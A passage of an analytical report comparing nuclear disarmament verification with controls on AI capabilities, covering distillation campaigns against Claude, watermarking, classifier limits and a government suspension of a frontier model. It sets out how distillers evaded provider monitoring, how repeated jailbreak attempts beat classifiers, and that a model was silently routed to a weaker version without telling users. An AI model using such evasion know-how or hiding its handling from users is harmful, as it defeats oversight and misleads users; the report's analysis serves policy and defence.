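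Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge will not stop a programme but will make early failures more likely, raise the cost and add years. He values the delay because it gives other governments time to act. In the condition *D* + *R* < *C*, forgetting lengthens the conversion time *C*. MacKenzie and Spinardi similarly suggest that, after a long enough gap, other countries might well detect an attempt to rebuild before it succeeded, especially if the state also had to produce fissile material again. A state with a hidden stock of weapons-grade metal and designers still in practice would need far less time.

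MacKenzie and Spinardi give three reasons for caution about their own argument. Nobody could be sure in 1942 that a bomb was possible, but everyone now knows it is, so a new team would not waste effort on doubts or dead ends. Relevant skills also survive outside weapons programmes, in the nuclear power industry and among people who work with precisely shaped explosive charges for armour-piercing weapons or mining. Finally, every well-documented programme was meant to produce a modern arsenal, so nobody knows how much skill a single crude bomb would take. Theodore Taylor, a former Los Alamos designer, argued in the 1970s that it would take rather little skill. He later signed a more cautious analysis, which held that even a group with stolen material would need several kinds of specialist with practical experience.

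Dennis adds his own reason, that tacit knowledge doesn't stay tacit. When biologists first learned to copy DNA with the polymerase chain reaction, each laboratory depended on the one technician who could make it work, but now laboratories buy a machine to do it. A disarmed state no longer has to retain the skills that manufacturers build into equipment, so *C* could shrink over the years even as the old designers die.

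### Three physicists without a weapons laboratory

In the 1960s, Livermore's Nth Country Experiment directly tested how far open literature could take a newcomer. The "Nth country" was whichever state got the bomb next. The laboratory asked young physicists, three in all, to design a working bomb with no weapons experience and no access to secret documents.

Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* reports that the students worked on the design part-time for three years, with a good deal of testing, a few controlled explosions and hours of computer modelling on punch cards. They submitted it in 1967. Officials then sent them to brief federal agencies and laboratories without telling them whether they had succeeded. After the last briefing, a Livermore weapons designer told them that their bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang".

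This counts against the strong version of the uninvention argument. Los Alamos had needed a large organisation to get from the physics to a design, and a handful of beginners did it some twenty years later in their spare hours. Knowing that a bomb could be built helped them. They also reasoned that a reactor was in effect a bomb running in slow motion, which let them draw on the literature of civilian nuclear power. MacKenzie and Spinardi list both advantages among the qualifications to their argument, and a disarmed state would have them too.

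But the three physicists only designed a bomb. They did not have to cast plutonium or make explosives without cracks, which had badly delayed the British and Soviet teams. They also relied on an experienced designer to judge their design. A real Nth country would have had no such person to ask and could have found out whether the design worked only by testing it. The experiment shows that a few capable people can recover the design of a first-generation weapon from public sources. It provides very little evidence about how long a country needs to produce the weapon itself, which is what inspectors have to worry about.

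### Taking apart the whole system

MacKenzie and Spinardi concentrate on the designers. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, widens the argument to everything that keeps designers at work. An arsenal needs factories, budgets, recruits, training and politicians who think it worth the money. Ritchie groups these into materials, competencies, institutions and meanings (shared beliefs about what the weapons are for). For disarmament to last, a country has to break the links among all four.

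Ritchie places the possible outcomes on a scale. At the low end, a state takes its warheads apart but keeps the components, plants and staff. At the high end, it gives up every means of production. Ritchie would extend the scale further, to limits on nuclear power, because a state with a mature civilian industry can rearm more easily than one without. (The Non-Proliferation Treaty guarantees a right to peaceful nuclear energy, so few states are likely to go that far.) He accepts that nothing on the scale is final, because a state determined to rebuild, whatever the time and cost, will probably manage it.

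Ritchie also borrows a distinction between weak and strong decline. In weak decline, a country stops making something but the parts of the system survive, so reversing course is fairly easy. In strong decline, the equipment has been scrapped and the people who knew how to use it have retired or died. Strong decline takes time because almost nothing disappears at first. A government that dismantled its last warhead yesterday is therefore still in weak decline, whatever treaty it has signed.

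No established nuclear power has disarmed, so all of this is somewhat speculative, as Ritchie says. His main example is the United States in the 1990s, which had no intention of disarming. When the Soviet Union collapsed, senior officials lost interest in nuclear weapons, ambitious officers avoided nuclear careers, and the laboratories lost experienced people. Critics called it "self-imposed structural disarmament". The government then reversed the decline. Know-how is lost when nobody maintains it, but a government that still has its laboratories and its money can stop the loss once it notices.

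The laboratories also found a partial substitute for nuclear tests. Benjamin Sims and Christopher Henke, sociologists who studied the laboratories after testing ended, describe how the laboratories rebuilt the credibility of their judgment around computer simulation and non-nuclear experiments. This complicates the uninvention argument because it suggests that an institution that loses one way of learning may develop another. MacKenzie and Spinardi's interviewees would have been wary of this substitute. One recalled that during an earlier pause in testing, which began in 1958, people started to believe their calculations, especially the younger staff once their older colleagues had left.

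### Iraq: watching what the scientists would need

Iraq's nuclear weapons programme was a good test of whether a rich state can use money to make up for missing skills. It began in the mid-1970s, and Western companies sold it furnaces, presses and high-speed cameras. Its scientists searched the open literature thoroughly and obtained computer programs relevant to weapons. By 1991 they had at least five bomb designs. Each improved on the one before, but an American designer who reviewed them called them "all primitive". The scientists still had no finished design and, according to Mackenzie and Spinardi's *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, not enough nuclear material for a single bomb.

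MacKenzie quotes an assessment that calls the lack of skilled people Iraq's "nuclear Achilles heel". Iraq was also set back in 1981, when Israel bombed the reactor that may have been the intended source of plutonium. Iraq then had to turn to uranium enrichment, which is harder. Still, after some fifteen years and a great deal of money, its purchases had not made up for its lack of experience. But by 1991 Iraq had several thousand people who had been through the failures.

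Iraq had also shown what such people might do if they could get the material. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, it began a crash effort to extract highly enriched uranium from research-reactor fuel that the IAEA inspected only about twice a year, but the war stopped the work. The agency learned of the plan only in 1995, when Saddam Hussein's son-in-law Hussein Kamel, who had run the weapons programmes, defected and Iraq handed over a large store of documents. By then the agency had shipped the uranium out of the country.

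After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes, and the IAEA took charge of the nuclear part. In October 1991 the Council approved a plan, in Resolution 715, for "ongoing monitoring and verification" after the equipment was destroyed, with no end date. In its part of the plan, the IAEA assumed that Iraq's scientists remembered their work and would exploit any useful material or machine they could get.

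The agency could not remove Iraq's knowledge, so it monitored what Iraq would need to use it. Inspectors tagged machine tools that Iraq could have turned to weapons work and checked that they stayed in place. They visited sites without notice and sampled rivers for traces of nuclear activity. They interviewed former programme staff and asked about their current work. From 1996, both Iraq and its supplier countries had to report sales of sensitive equipment, so inspectors could compare the reports. Iraq refused to accept Resolution 715 until November 1993. The agency has had few mandates as intrusive before or since.

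In October 1997 the IAEA reported to the Council that it saw no sign that Iraq had built a nuclear weapon or retained any physical ability to produce a significant amount of weapons-usable material. It held the same view in 1998. It also warned that no search of a whole country can rule out small, easily hidden objects, and that monitoring might well miss it if Iraq bought weapons-usable material directly from abroad. Buying the material would have let Iraq do without an enrichment plant, which inspectors had the best chance of noticing.

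The inspectors left in December 1998, after months of disputes over access and just before American and British air strikes, and did not return until November 2002. In March 2003, after more than 200 inspections, the agency's director general told the Council that he had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. The United States and its allies invaded that month.

The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country afterwards, had full control of the territory and custody of many of the officials, which inspectors never get. It reported in 2004 that Saddam Hussein had ended the nuclear programme in 1991, and that it had found no concerted effort to restart the programme. It also found that the expertise had decayed over the following years, even though Saddam valued his scientists and wanted to keep them. This is probably the closest MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument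 has come to a field test. The decay took about a decade, while the country was under sanctions and the specialists could not practise their trade.

The search also confirmed the agency's warning. In 2003 Mahdi Obeidi, who had led the work on centrifuges, gave the Americans design documents and some centrifuge parts that he had buried in his garden twelve years earlier. Inspectors had missed them despite years of intrusive inspection. The documents and parts would have saved a new programme time, but it would still have needed an enrichment plant with thousands of centrifuges, which inspectors would have had a much better chance of detecting.

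Monitoring appears to have worked in Iraq. But the bombing of 1991 had destroyed much of the equipment, and trade sanctions restricted what Iraq could buy, so nobody can say how monitoring would have performed alone. Monitoring was less successful at persuading governments. In October 2002, American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, and most of them held to that view through months of inspections that found nothing. Those findings carried less weight than they deserved because Iraq had lied for years and had secretly destroyed some of its weapons without keeping proper records, and because inspectors had been absent for four years.

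### South Africa: reconstructing the past

South Africa had built six bombs and started on a seventh when President F. W. de Klerk ended the programme in 1990. Engineers dismantled the weapons in secret. The country joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991 without mentioning them, and de Klerk did not tell parliament about them until March 1993. The IAEA therefore could not watch the dismantling and had to establish afterwards whether South Africa had declared all the highly enriched uranium it had produced.

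This was a question of completeness, which inspectors answered largely from the records of one enrichment plant. They drew up a material balance for the plant's whole working life, subtracting the uranium-235 in the depleted waste from the amount fed in, to calculate how much enriched uranium it should have produced.

Even a small error in measuring a plant's waste can matter. Suppose a plant has processed 200 tonnes of natural uranium, containing about 1,420 kg of uranium-235, and nearly all of it is now waste. If inspectors believe that the waste contains 0.46% uranium-235 when the true figure is 0.45%, they will underestimate production by about 20 kg, which is most of a significant quantity. A plant's early years are usually the worst recorded. In South Africa, the agency's first calculation showed an apparent discrepancy, and inspectors went back to the daily operating records to account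 for it.

They could do so because the government helped. It let inspectors visit any site they asked for, including the nuclear test shafts it had dug in the Kalahari desert, and talk to people who had worked on the bombs. The state had sensibly destroyed most of the design documents, which would be dangerous in anyone's hands, but the production records survived. In 1993 the agency concluded that the amount of uranium South Africa had declared was consistent with what the plant could have made.

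South Africa kept the uranium, under IAEA safeguards. This was a generous arrangement for a country that still had its bomb-makers, compared with Iraq, where the agency took such material away. Other governments have been comfortable with it mostly because South Africa's intentions have changed. Ritchie treats irreversibility as equal parts intent and capacity, but in this case intent matters more.

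The programme's small size helped. According to Mackenzie and Spinardi, American intelligence had been able to follow the programme in reasonable detail even while it was secret, so the Americans, as well as the agency, could have caught a false declaration. The same intelligence services had missed most of what was going on in Iraq before 1991.

Inspectors in Iraq had more legal power than those in South Africa and used it for longer, yet their conclusion convinced fewer people, mainly because Iraq cooperated less. Cooperation changes the value of all the other evidence. A missing document that looked like poor filing in South Africa looked like concealment in Iraq. But cooperation cannot be imposed, so a monitoring plan that depends on it will fail in the countries that cause the most concern. The monitoring plan in Iraq worked without much goodwill because a bomb still needed uranium,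 centrifuges and years of visible work.

Neither country's inspections covered people who took their skills abroad or used them for someone else. In 2004 South African police found containers of equipment for an enrichment plant, which had been built for Libya in a factory near Johannesburg. One of the firms involved had supplied South Africa's own enrichment programme. The agency could account for every gram of uranium and still not detect this work.

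### Giving weapons scientists other work

When the Soviet Union collapsed, tens of thousands of weapons scientists were left with little or no pay, and Western governments feared that some would sell their skills abroad. In 1992 the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed to set up the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow, which paid weapons scientists to do civilian research. The US Energy Department ran similar programmes. They were part of a wider American effort to help the Soviet successor states secure and dismantle their weapons. Ritchie cites that effort as an example of governing the end of a system instead of letting it run down.

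The best evidence that the grants did some good is a survey of 602 Russian scientists that Deborah Yarsike Ball and Theodore Gerber published in 2005. About one in five said they would consider working in a country such as North Korea or Iran, and those who had received Western grants were less likely to say so. But scientists who would consider such a job might never take one, and those who won grants may have had better prospects to begin with.

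Auditors from the US Government Accountability Office were less impressed in 2007, when they examined a sample of the Energy Department's projects and found that more than half of the scientists on the payroll had never claimed any experience with weapons of mass destruction. Officials at several of the institutes said their staff no longer posed a risk. By then, some of the money was paying for ordinary research and for hiring younger people who had never worked on a weapon.

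It is hard to judge whether the grants succeeded. If no scientist left for North Korea, the grants may have prevented it, or perhaps few would have gone anyway. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* asks where new nuclear states get their workforce, if not from former Soviet scientists. If they mostly train their own people, as Iraq did, then the programmes addressed a real danger but not the main one.

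Paying weapons scientists can also conflict with waiting for their skills to fade. A physicist who moves from bomb design to cancer research will gradually lose the old judgment, but one who takes a civilian contract at the same institute, with the same equipment and colleagues, may keep most of it. Grants for this second kind of work were easier to arrange. They gave scientists a reason to stay in their own country and made it simpler to keep track of them, but they probably also preserved some of their weapons skills.

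## Findings, designs and model outputs that pass a capability on

People can copy a bomb drawing, a research paper or a saved answer from an AI model to many places at once, whereas an engineer who takes a job abroad can work in only one country at a time. Anyone who receives a copy can use it to rebuild part of the capability that produced the original.

A good enough count will show that 8 kg of plutonium is missing from a store, but it can't detect a copied file because the original is still there. A log may record that the file left and where it went first, but the recipient can pass on another copy that no log records. Even perfect oversight at the source can therefore show only what left, not who has it now. How much this matters depends on what recipients still need before they can use the capability.

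### A magazine, two flu papers and a smuggler's files

In early 1979 *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, was preparing an article by the freelance writer Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no access to secret documents and had pieced the design together from encyclopaedias, interviews and tours of weapons plants. The magazine sent material to the US Department of Energy to check its accuracy, and the government went to court to stop publication. It argued that the Atomic Energy Act made weapon-design information secret from the moment anyone thought of it, even a private citizen working from public sources. In March a federal judge, Robert Warren, barred the magazine from printing the article. He accepted that it wasn't a do-it-yourself guide, but he thought it might help a medium-sized country get a hydrogen bomb sooner.

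The injunction delayed the article for six months, but the ideas became public anyway. In May a researcher found weapons reports, declassified by mistake, on the open shelves of the library at Los Alamos. Then Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who studied nuclear weapons as a hobby, wrote his own account of the design in a letter to a senator and sent copies to newspapers. A Madison paper printed it on 16 September. The government dropped the case the next day, and *The Progressive* ran Morland's article in November. By going to court, officials had also confirmed that Morland was at least partly right. But to build a hydrogen bomb, a reader still needed a working fission bomb to set it off, special materials and experienced engineers. No country is publicly known to have built one from the article.

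The dispute over bird flu research began in 2011, after teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin made versions of the H5N1 virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers often use as a stand-in for people. In December an American advisory board on biosecurity asked *Science* and *Nature* to print the teams' conclusions without the details that would let others repeat the work. Officials would give the full papers only to people with a good reason to see them. Nobody could work out how to restrict access in this way, and at a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 most of the experts favoured publishing in full after a delay. In March the board reviewed revised versions and changed its mind, supporting publication of Kawaoka's paper unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to six. *Nature* published in May and *Science*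 in June.

Control formally ended with publication, but it had been weakening for months. Fouchier had described his results at a conference in Malta in September 2011, before the board gave its advice, and editors and reviewers already had the manuscripts. To reproduce the work, readers of the papers still needed the virus, a suitable laboratory and the hands-on skill that weapons designers also depend on. The delay also had a drawback, because scientists tracking bird flu in the wild wanted the findings to help them recognise dangerous changes.

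The third case is the smuggling network behind the enrichment equipment that police found in South Africa in 2004. Its organiser, A. Q. Khan, had led Pakistan's uranium enrichment work, and his network dealt in bomb designs as well as centrifuges. Libya received paper designs, which it surrendered in 2004, saying it had never used them. Swiss investigators later found electronic designs on computers belonging to the Tinners, a family of engineers who had worked for Khan. In November 2007 the Swiss government ordered officials to destroy the files, which they did under IAEA supervision.

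In 2008 the IAEA reported that much of the network's sensitive information was in electronic form, which made it easier to use and pass on. The agency could not rule out that other people had copies. In 2009 the Swiss government acknowledged that more of the material had turned up in its own prosecutors' archives. The destruction also removed evidence that prosecutors wanted for their case against the Tinners. A buyer with the drawings still had to obtain plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which inspectors could keep looking for.

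### How one model learns from another's answers

A company that hosts an AI model sends millions of answers a day to its account holders. A competitor with an account can save these answers and train its own model on them, which is called distillation. In testimony to a US Senate committee, Toner (2026) defined distillation as prompting one model to generate outputs that developers can use as training data for another.

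The developer of the weaker model, known as the student, collects a large set of questions and puts them to the stronger model, the teacher. It saves the answers, often with the teacher's working, and fine-tunes the student on them. The student goes through each saved answer predicting one word at a time (strictly, one token, which may be only part of a word). The training algorithm then works out a penalty:

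penalty = − Σ log *p*(next word of the teacher's answer, given the question and the words before it),

where *p* is the probability the student gave to the word the teacher actually used. If the student gave that word a 10% chance, the penalty for the word is 2.3, using natural logarithms. If it gave the word a 50% chance, the penalty is 0.7. The algorithm adjusts the student's weights to bring the total down. After enough examples, the student tends to answer new questions in the teacher's way, and if the examples showed their working, it will usually show its own.

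A company that distils its own model can use much more information than an outsider can. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an industry body, explains that authorised distillers may have access to the teacher's internal probabilities or to the activity inside it. Suppose the teacher gives "falls" a 70% chance of being the next word, "drops" 25% and everything else 5%. The company can train the student on all those figures, but an outsider typically sees only the word the teacher chose. An outsider's student therefore tends to need more examples to learn the same thing. Companies routinely use authorised distillation to make small models that are cheap to run or fit on a phone.

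### How many answers it takes

Published figures vary widely with what the student model is supposed to learn. In 2023 a Stanford team built a model called Alpaca by fine-tuning a small Meta model on 52,000 examples, generated by an OpenAI model for less than $500. In a small blind comparison, Alpaca did about as well as the OpenAI model.

Arnav Gudibande and colleagues tested that kind of result more strictly later that year, in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They trained several student models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters judged about 70% of the students' answers to be at least as good as ChatGPT's. On tests of factual knowledge and coding, however, the students had hardly narrowed the gap, except on tasks that the training examples covered well. They had picked up ChatGPT's confident style more than its ability. Starting from a stronger student model helped more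 than adding imitation data.

By 2025 student models were much stronger, and teacher models could supply long worked solutions. In *s1: Simple test-time scaling*, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues collected 59,000 questions with worked answers from a Google model and selected 1,000. They fine-tuned an open-weight model on these in under half an hour, using 16 advanced chips. Its score on a difficult mathematics exam rose from 27% to 50%, and training on all 59,000 examples gave only a slightly higher score. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used about 800,000 examples to distil its R1 model into smaller ones. One of them scored 73% on the same exam, compared with 47% for a model of the same size that DeepSeek had trained by trial and error.

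A thousand good examples may therefore be enough to bring out a narrow skill in a model that already has most of the necessary knowledge, while a broad set of abilities seems to take hundreds of thousands or more. None of these studies measured how many examples it would take to bring a student model close to the best models of 2026. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, claims in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that distillation can produce significant gains in coding and reasoning with fewer exchanges than the campaigns it detected had collected, but it doesn't say how many fewer.

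### What the student does not get

The student does not receive the teacher's weights or its original training data. It also learns little about subjects that neither the examples nor its own earlier training covered. The distiller still needs a capable model to start from and the computing power to train it, so distillation helps a newcomer less than it helps a company that is only slightly behind.

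A student model trained on a teacher model's answers may not get the teacher's safeguards. A hosted model's provider can run separate programs that block dangerous requests, and it can close a customer's account. Training on the model's answers won't reproduce either of these. Refusals can carry over if the training examples include them, but a developer that wants a capable student has little reason to keep them. Gudibande and colleagues found that training on ChatGPT's answers made their students less likely to produce abusive text, so the loss of safeguards isn't automatic.

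Tests of Chinese models fit the idea that safeguards get lost, but they don't prove it. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* cites a 2025 US government evaluation in which DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used common tricks for getting around safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models tested. The difference may instead be because DeepSeek put less effort into safety training, whatever data it used.

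Anthropic claims that distilling a leading model can help a student model reach dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even when the saved exchanges contain little about those subjects. This is plausible if the student already has the relevant knowledge and the exchanges teach it to reason better. The claim seems to conflict with Gudibande and colleagues' finding that students improved mainly on tasks close to their training examples, although those students were small and were trained on far less reasoning. Anthropic has not published the experiments behind its claim. If the claim is right, blocking dangerous questions will not prevent a dangerous capability from spreading, because harmless answers can pass on part of it.

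### What the developers counted in 2026

In February 2026 OpenAI sent a memo about distillation to a committee of the US House of Representatives. Mahmood testified to the same committee that in the memo OpenAI accused Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, of using "sophisticated, multi-stage pipelines" to copy American models. Google described similar activity. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published on 23 February, is the most detailed early account. It described over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and attributed them to DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. None of the three had replied publicly when TechInformed reported the accusation.

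Anthropic's September report accused seven Chinese companies of further campaigns and gave figures for five of them. The daily averages below are totals divided by days, and those for May to July assume the campaigns lasted all three months.

| Company | Exchanges in the February account | Exchanges in the September account | Period of the later count | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
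| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | Not named | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | Not named | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No figure | | |

The seventh company, SenseTime, bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, which doesn't require any contact with Claude. But SenseTime also used Claude to write its distillation software and to launch and monitor training runs, so some of its own work passed through Anthropic's servers. A buyer that never used Claude would be much harder for Anthropic to notice.

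These counts come from Anthropic, which competes with the firms it accuses and campaigns for limits on selling them chips. Outsiders can't check its logs. Not every exchange was a training example, either. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected, and Alibaba also used Claude for ordinary engineering work. Still, the totals are so large compared with those in the published experiments that even a small usable fraction would be a lot of data.

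In the February cases, Anthropic could often recognise the campaigns by their pattern of requests. Tens of thousands of variations on one request, spread over hundreds of accounts and all aimed at one valuable skill, look suspicious even if a single request, such as asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst, looks harmless. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent requests in coordinated bursts. Anthropic attributed campaigns to particular companies partly by network addresses and request metadata, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

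The later campaigns should have been harder to spot. According to Anthropic, Moonshot secretly forwarded its own customers' requests to Claude, presented Claude's replies as coming from its Kimi models, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. In one ten-day period it sent almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts, an average of fewer than six per account per day, which is light use even for one person. Real customers had written the requests, so the requests would have lacked the repetitive structure that revealed the earlier campaigns. A provider has to link the accounts to find this sort of activity, since each one may look normal on its own.

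Connecting them also requires examining what people sent. Some of Moonshot's customers had submitted confidential code, and one apparently worked with surveillance footage for the Chinese military. These customers thought they were using Kimi and did not know that an American company could see their requests.

### The accusation about Kimi K3

Moonshot unveiled its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026. Six days later Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, wrote that the United States had information that Moonshot had distilled Fable, then Anthropic's most capable generally available model, to develop K3. The Straits Times' *White House accuses China’s Moonshot of stealing Anthropic AI* quotes his claim that Moonshot had built an internal platform for distilling American models that let it switch between access methods to avoid detection. He published no evidence with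 the accusation.

Moonshot had not replied publicly by 23 July, according to *White House accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing US technology* (Hamit, 2026). The Chinese government had rejected similar accusations before, attributing the country's progress to its own research, investment and international cooperation.

Users had been suspicious since Kimi K3's release. The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3 в краже технологий Anthropic*, a Russian-language report, mentions a widely shared screenshot in which K3 called itself Claude. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety group Redwood Research, then analysed a larger number of K3's answers and found that it identified itself as Claude in a significant share of them. This is decent evidence that Claude's outputs were in the training data. It doesn't show how much they improved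 the model, or how they got there, since the public web is also full of conversations with Claude.

Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, had said the day before Kratsios's post that officials were finding "watermarks" of American models on many Chinese ones, but he didn't explain what he meant. A developer can statistically watermark its model's text by slightly favouring certain words. A 2024 study by Tom Sander and colleagues, *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, found that a student model trained on such text picks up a detectable trace. In their experiments, the trace was clear even when only 5% of the training text was watermarked. Evidence like that could settle whether Moonshot used a particular model's outputs, if the government had it and let others examine it.

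Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reported that researchers objected to the lack of evidence for the claims, and that some pointed to K3's own technical innovations. Others doubted that Fable could have been the main source of K3's abilities, because it was released so shortly before K3. The timing is a good argument against Fable being the main source, but a weak one against any use of it. Fine-tuning comes late in a model's development and can take as little as half an hour, as the experiment with 1,000 examples showed.

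Anthropic's September report supports a narrower version of the accusation. It describes extensive distillation by Moonshot, but it names Opus, a less capable Claude model than Fable, as the main target and doesn't mention K3. The government may have information that Anthropic left out. From what has been published, it seems likely that Moonshot trained models on Claude's answers, but the claim about Fable and K3 remains unproven.

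Nobody outside Moonshot can say how much K3 owes to distillation. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*, a newsletter article that favours stronger action against Chinese developers, admits that the share is unknown. American security agencies went further in a joint advisory on 8 September, quoted by CyberScoop, which said that distillation campaigns "form the core—not merely a supplement" of Chinese companies' AI strategy. The number of exchanges can't establish that. A proper test would be to retrain K3 without the American outputs and compare the two versions, but this would be very expensive and Moonshot has no reason to do it.

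### Before enough has been collected, and afterwards

Usage monitoring can interfere with distillation while the answers are still on the provider's servers. How long it has depends on how fast the distiller collects. If the distiller needs *N* useful examples, receives *r* answers a day and can use a fraction *u* of them, collection takes

*N* / (*r* × *u*) days.

The 800,000 examples that DeepSeek used to distil R1 give a rough target. A distiller that can use every answer would need 27 days to collect that many at the rate of Moonshot's forwarded requests, about 30,000 a day. At the peak rate of Alibaba's campaign, nearly 3 million exchanges a day, it would need less than seven hours. Detection and response have to be completed within the collection time, or the condition *D* + *R* < *C* fails before anyone has started training.

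Providers can lengthen that period by blocking suspicious requests and banning whole networks of accounts, which reduces *r*. They can also make each answer less useful for training, which reduces *u*, for example by showing customers a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the full version. If only a quarter of the answers are usable, the 27 days become about 107, but the seven hours become little more than one day. Identity checks make new accounts harder to get, though honest customers have to go through them too.

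Distillers have responded to these measures by switching accounts or models. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another. Zhipu stopped trying to obtain Fable's cyber skills after the model's safeguards hindered it, but its employees then turned to an older Claude model and another American company's best model because they thought those had weaker protection. One provider's defences may therefore mostly divert distillers to whichever provider has the weakest. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic began sharing information about distillation attempts through the Frontier Model Forum in April, according to The Insider. American AI companies have also asked Congress for protection from competition law so that they can cooperate more closely.

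The MiniMax case shows how little early detection may achieve. Anthropic discovered MiniMax's distillation campaign while it was still running and before MiniMax had released the model it was training, but more than 13 million exchanges had already taken place. A nuclear inspector can say that a thief with 2 kg of plutonium does not have enough for a bomb, but distillation has no such threshold. If a provider cuts off a campaign halfway, the distiller keeps half the data and probably gets a somewhat weaker student model.

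Once the distiller has saved the answers, it can train on them without querying the teacher again. Closing its accounts does not remove the saved answers, and the provider cannot find out how many copies exist or who has bought one. If the distiller publishes the student's weights, as Moonshot had announced it would do with K3 on 27 July, people who never had an account with the original provider can use the result.

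Governments can still punish companies for what they took. Bessent threatened sanctions, and Transformer suggested that putting Moonshot on a US trade blacklist might scare off enough American customers to make the company change its behaviour. There is little sign so far that such threats work. In April, Kratsios promised action against what he called "industrial-scale" campaigns, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubted that the plan would frighten Chinese laboratories. The largest campaign Anthropic has measured took place in the three months after Kratsios' promise, although better detection may explain some of the increase in Anthropic's figures.

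The providers' main advantage is that their models keep improving. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours, which suggests that an older model's outputs lose commercial value quickly. Monitoring can still protect the next model after failing to protect the last one. This helps more against competitors than against people who want to do harm, since a model that can already assist an attack is still useful to an attacker after a better one comes out.

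## Hosted, published and stolen model weights

Anthropic could close the accounts that Chinese companies used for distillation because every request to Claude passed through computers it controlled. Someone who has a model's weights can run it without an account. How much a developer can see and stop therefore depends on who has a copy of the weights.

| Situation | Who holds a copy? | Who sees how people use it? | Who can stop the use? |
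|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted | The developer, sometimes with cloud companies that run the model for it | The developer | The developer, or a government that can give it orders |
| Published | Anyone who has downloaded the file | Each user, and any company whose servers the user rents | Nobody, for all the copies at once |
| Stolen | The developer, the thief and anyone the thief shares it with | The developer sees its own customers but not the thief | For the stolen copy, only someone who can find the thief's machines |

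### What a developer can do with a hosted model

To investigate misuse, a developer needs a record of what people asked and what the model answered. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it required customers to let it keep their data for 30 days. The company conceded in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that customers disliked this, but it wanted the records to study jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that get round a model's safeguards.

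Nobody could read all those records, so developers rely on classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers during a conversation and block the ones that look dangerous. Because dangerous requests are rare, even a good classifier produces mostly false alarms. Suppose one request in 100,000 is dangerous, and a classifier catches 99% of the dangerous requests but flags 1% of the harmless ones. It will flag about a thousand harmless requests for every dangerous one it catches, so the developer can't sensibly ban everyone it flags.

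A developer that hosts a model can look for repeated attempts to misuse it. If a classifier misses 1% of dangerous requests and someone tries 100 variations, the chance that at least one gets through is about 63%, assuming the attempts are independent. If the developer suspends the account after ten blocked requests, the chance falls to about 10%. But the user can get back to 63% by opening nine more accounts, so the benefit of suspension depends on the developer recognising the same person on a new account.

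Anthropic also sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that a minor jailbreak then usually gets the user only a harmless answer that the classifier would otherwise have blocked. The drawback is that the classifiers also block some of programmers' ordinary work.

A developer can also retrain the model or its classifiers, and everyone's next request goes to the new version. It can send some requests to a weaker model. Fable 5 initially did this without telling the user when a request concerned advanced AI development. Fortune (2026) reported that researchers found this in a long safety document and objected, and that Anthropic's critics soon got at least part of what they wanted. Their complaint seems reasonable, because a company can use the same method to secretly hinder rivals as well as weapon-makers.

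Finally, the developer can withdraw access from one customer or all of them. Anthropic banned and reported accounts that had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. In June 2026, Anthropic withdrew two models from everyone.

### Eighteen days of export controls on Fable 5

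Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on Tuesday 9 June. On the same day it gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The government learned of their report.

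On 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all its customers that day. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, this was the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model.

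Anthropic complied but objected. The government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern, and officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. Anthropic argued that recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people over such a jailbreak would essentially halt new releases across the industry if the same standard applied to every developer. It accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent statutory process "grounded in technical facts".

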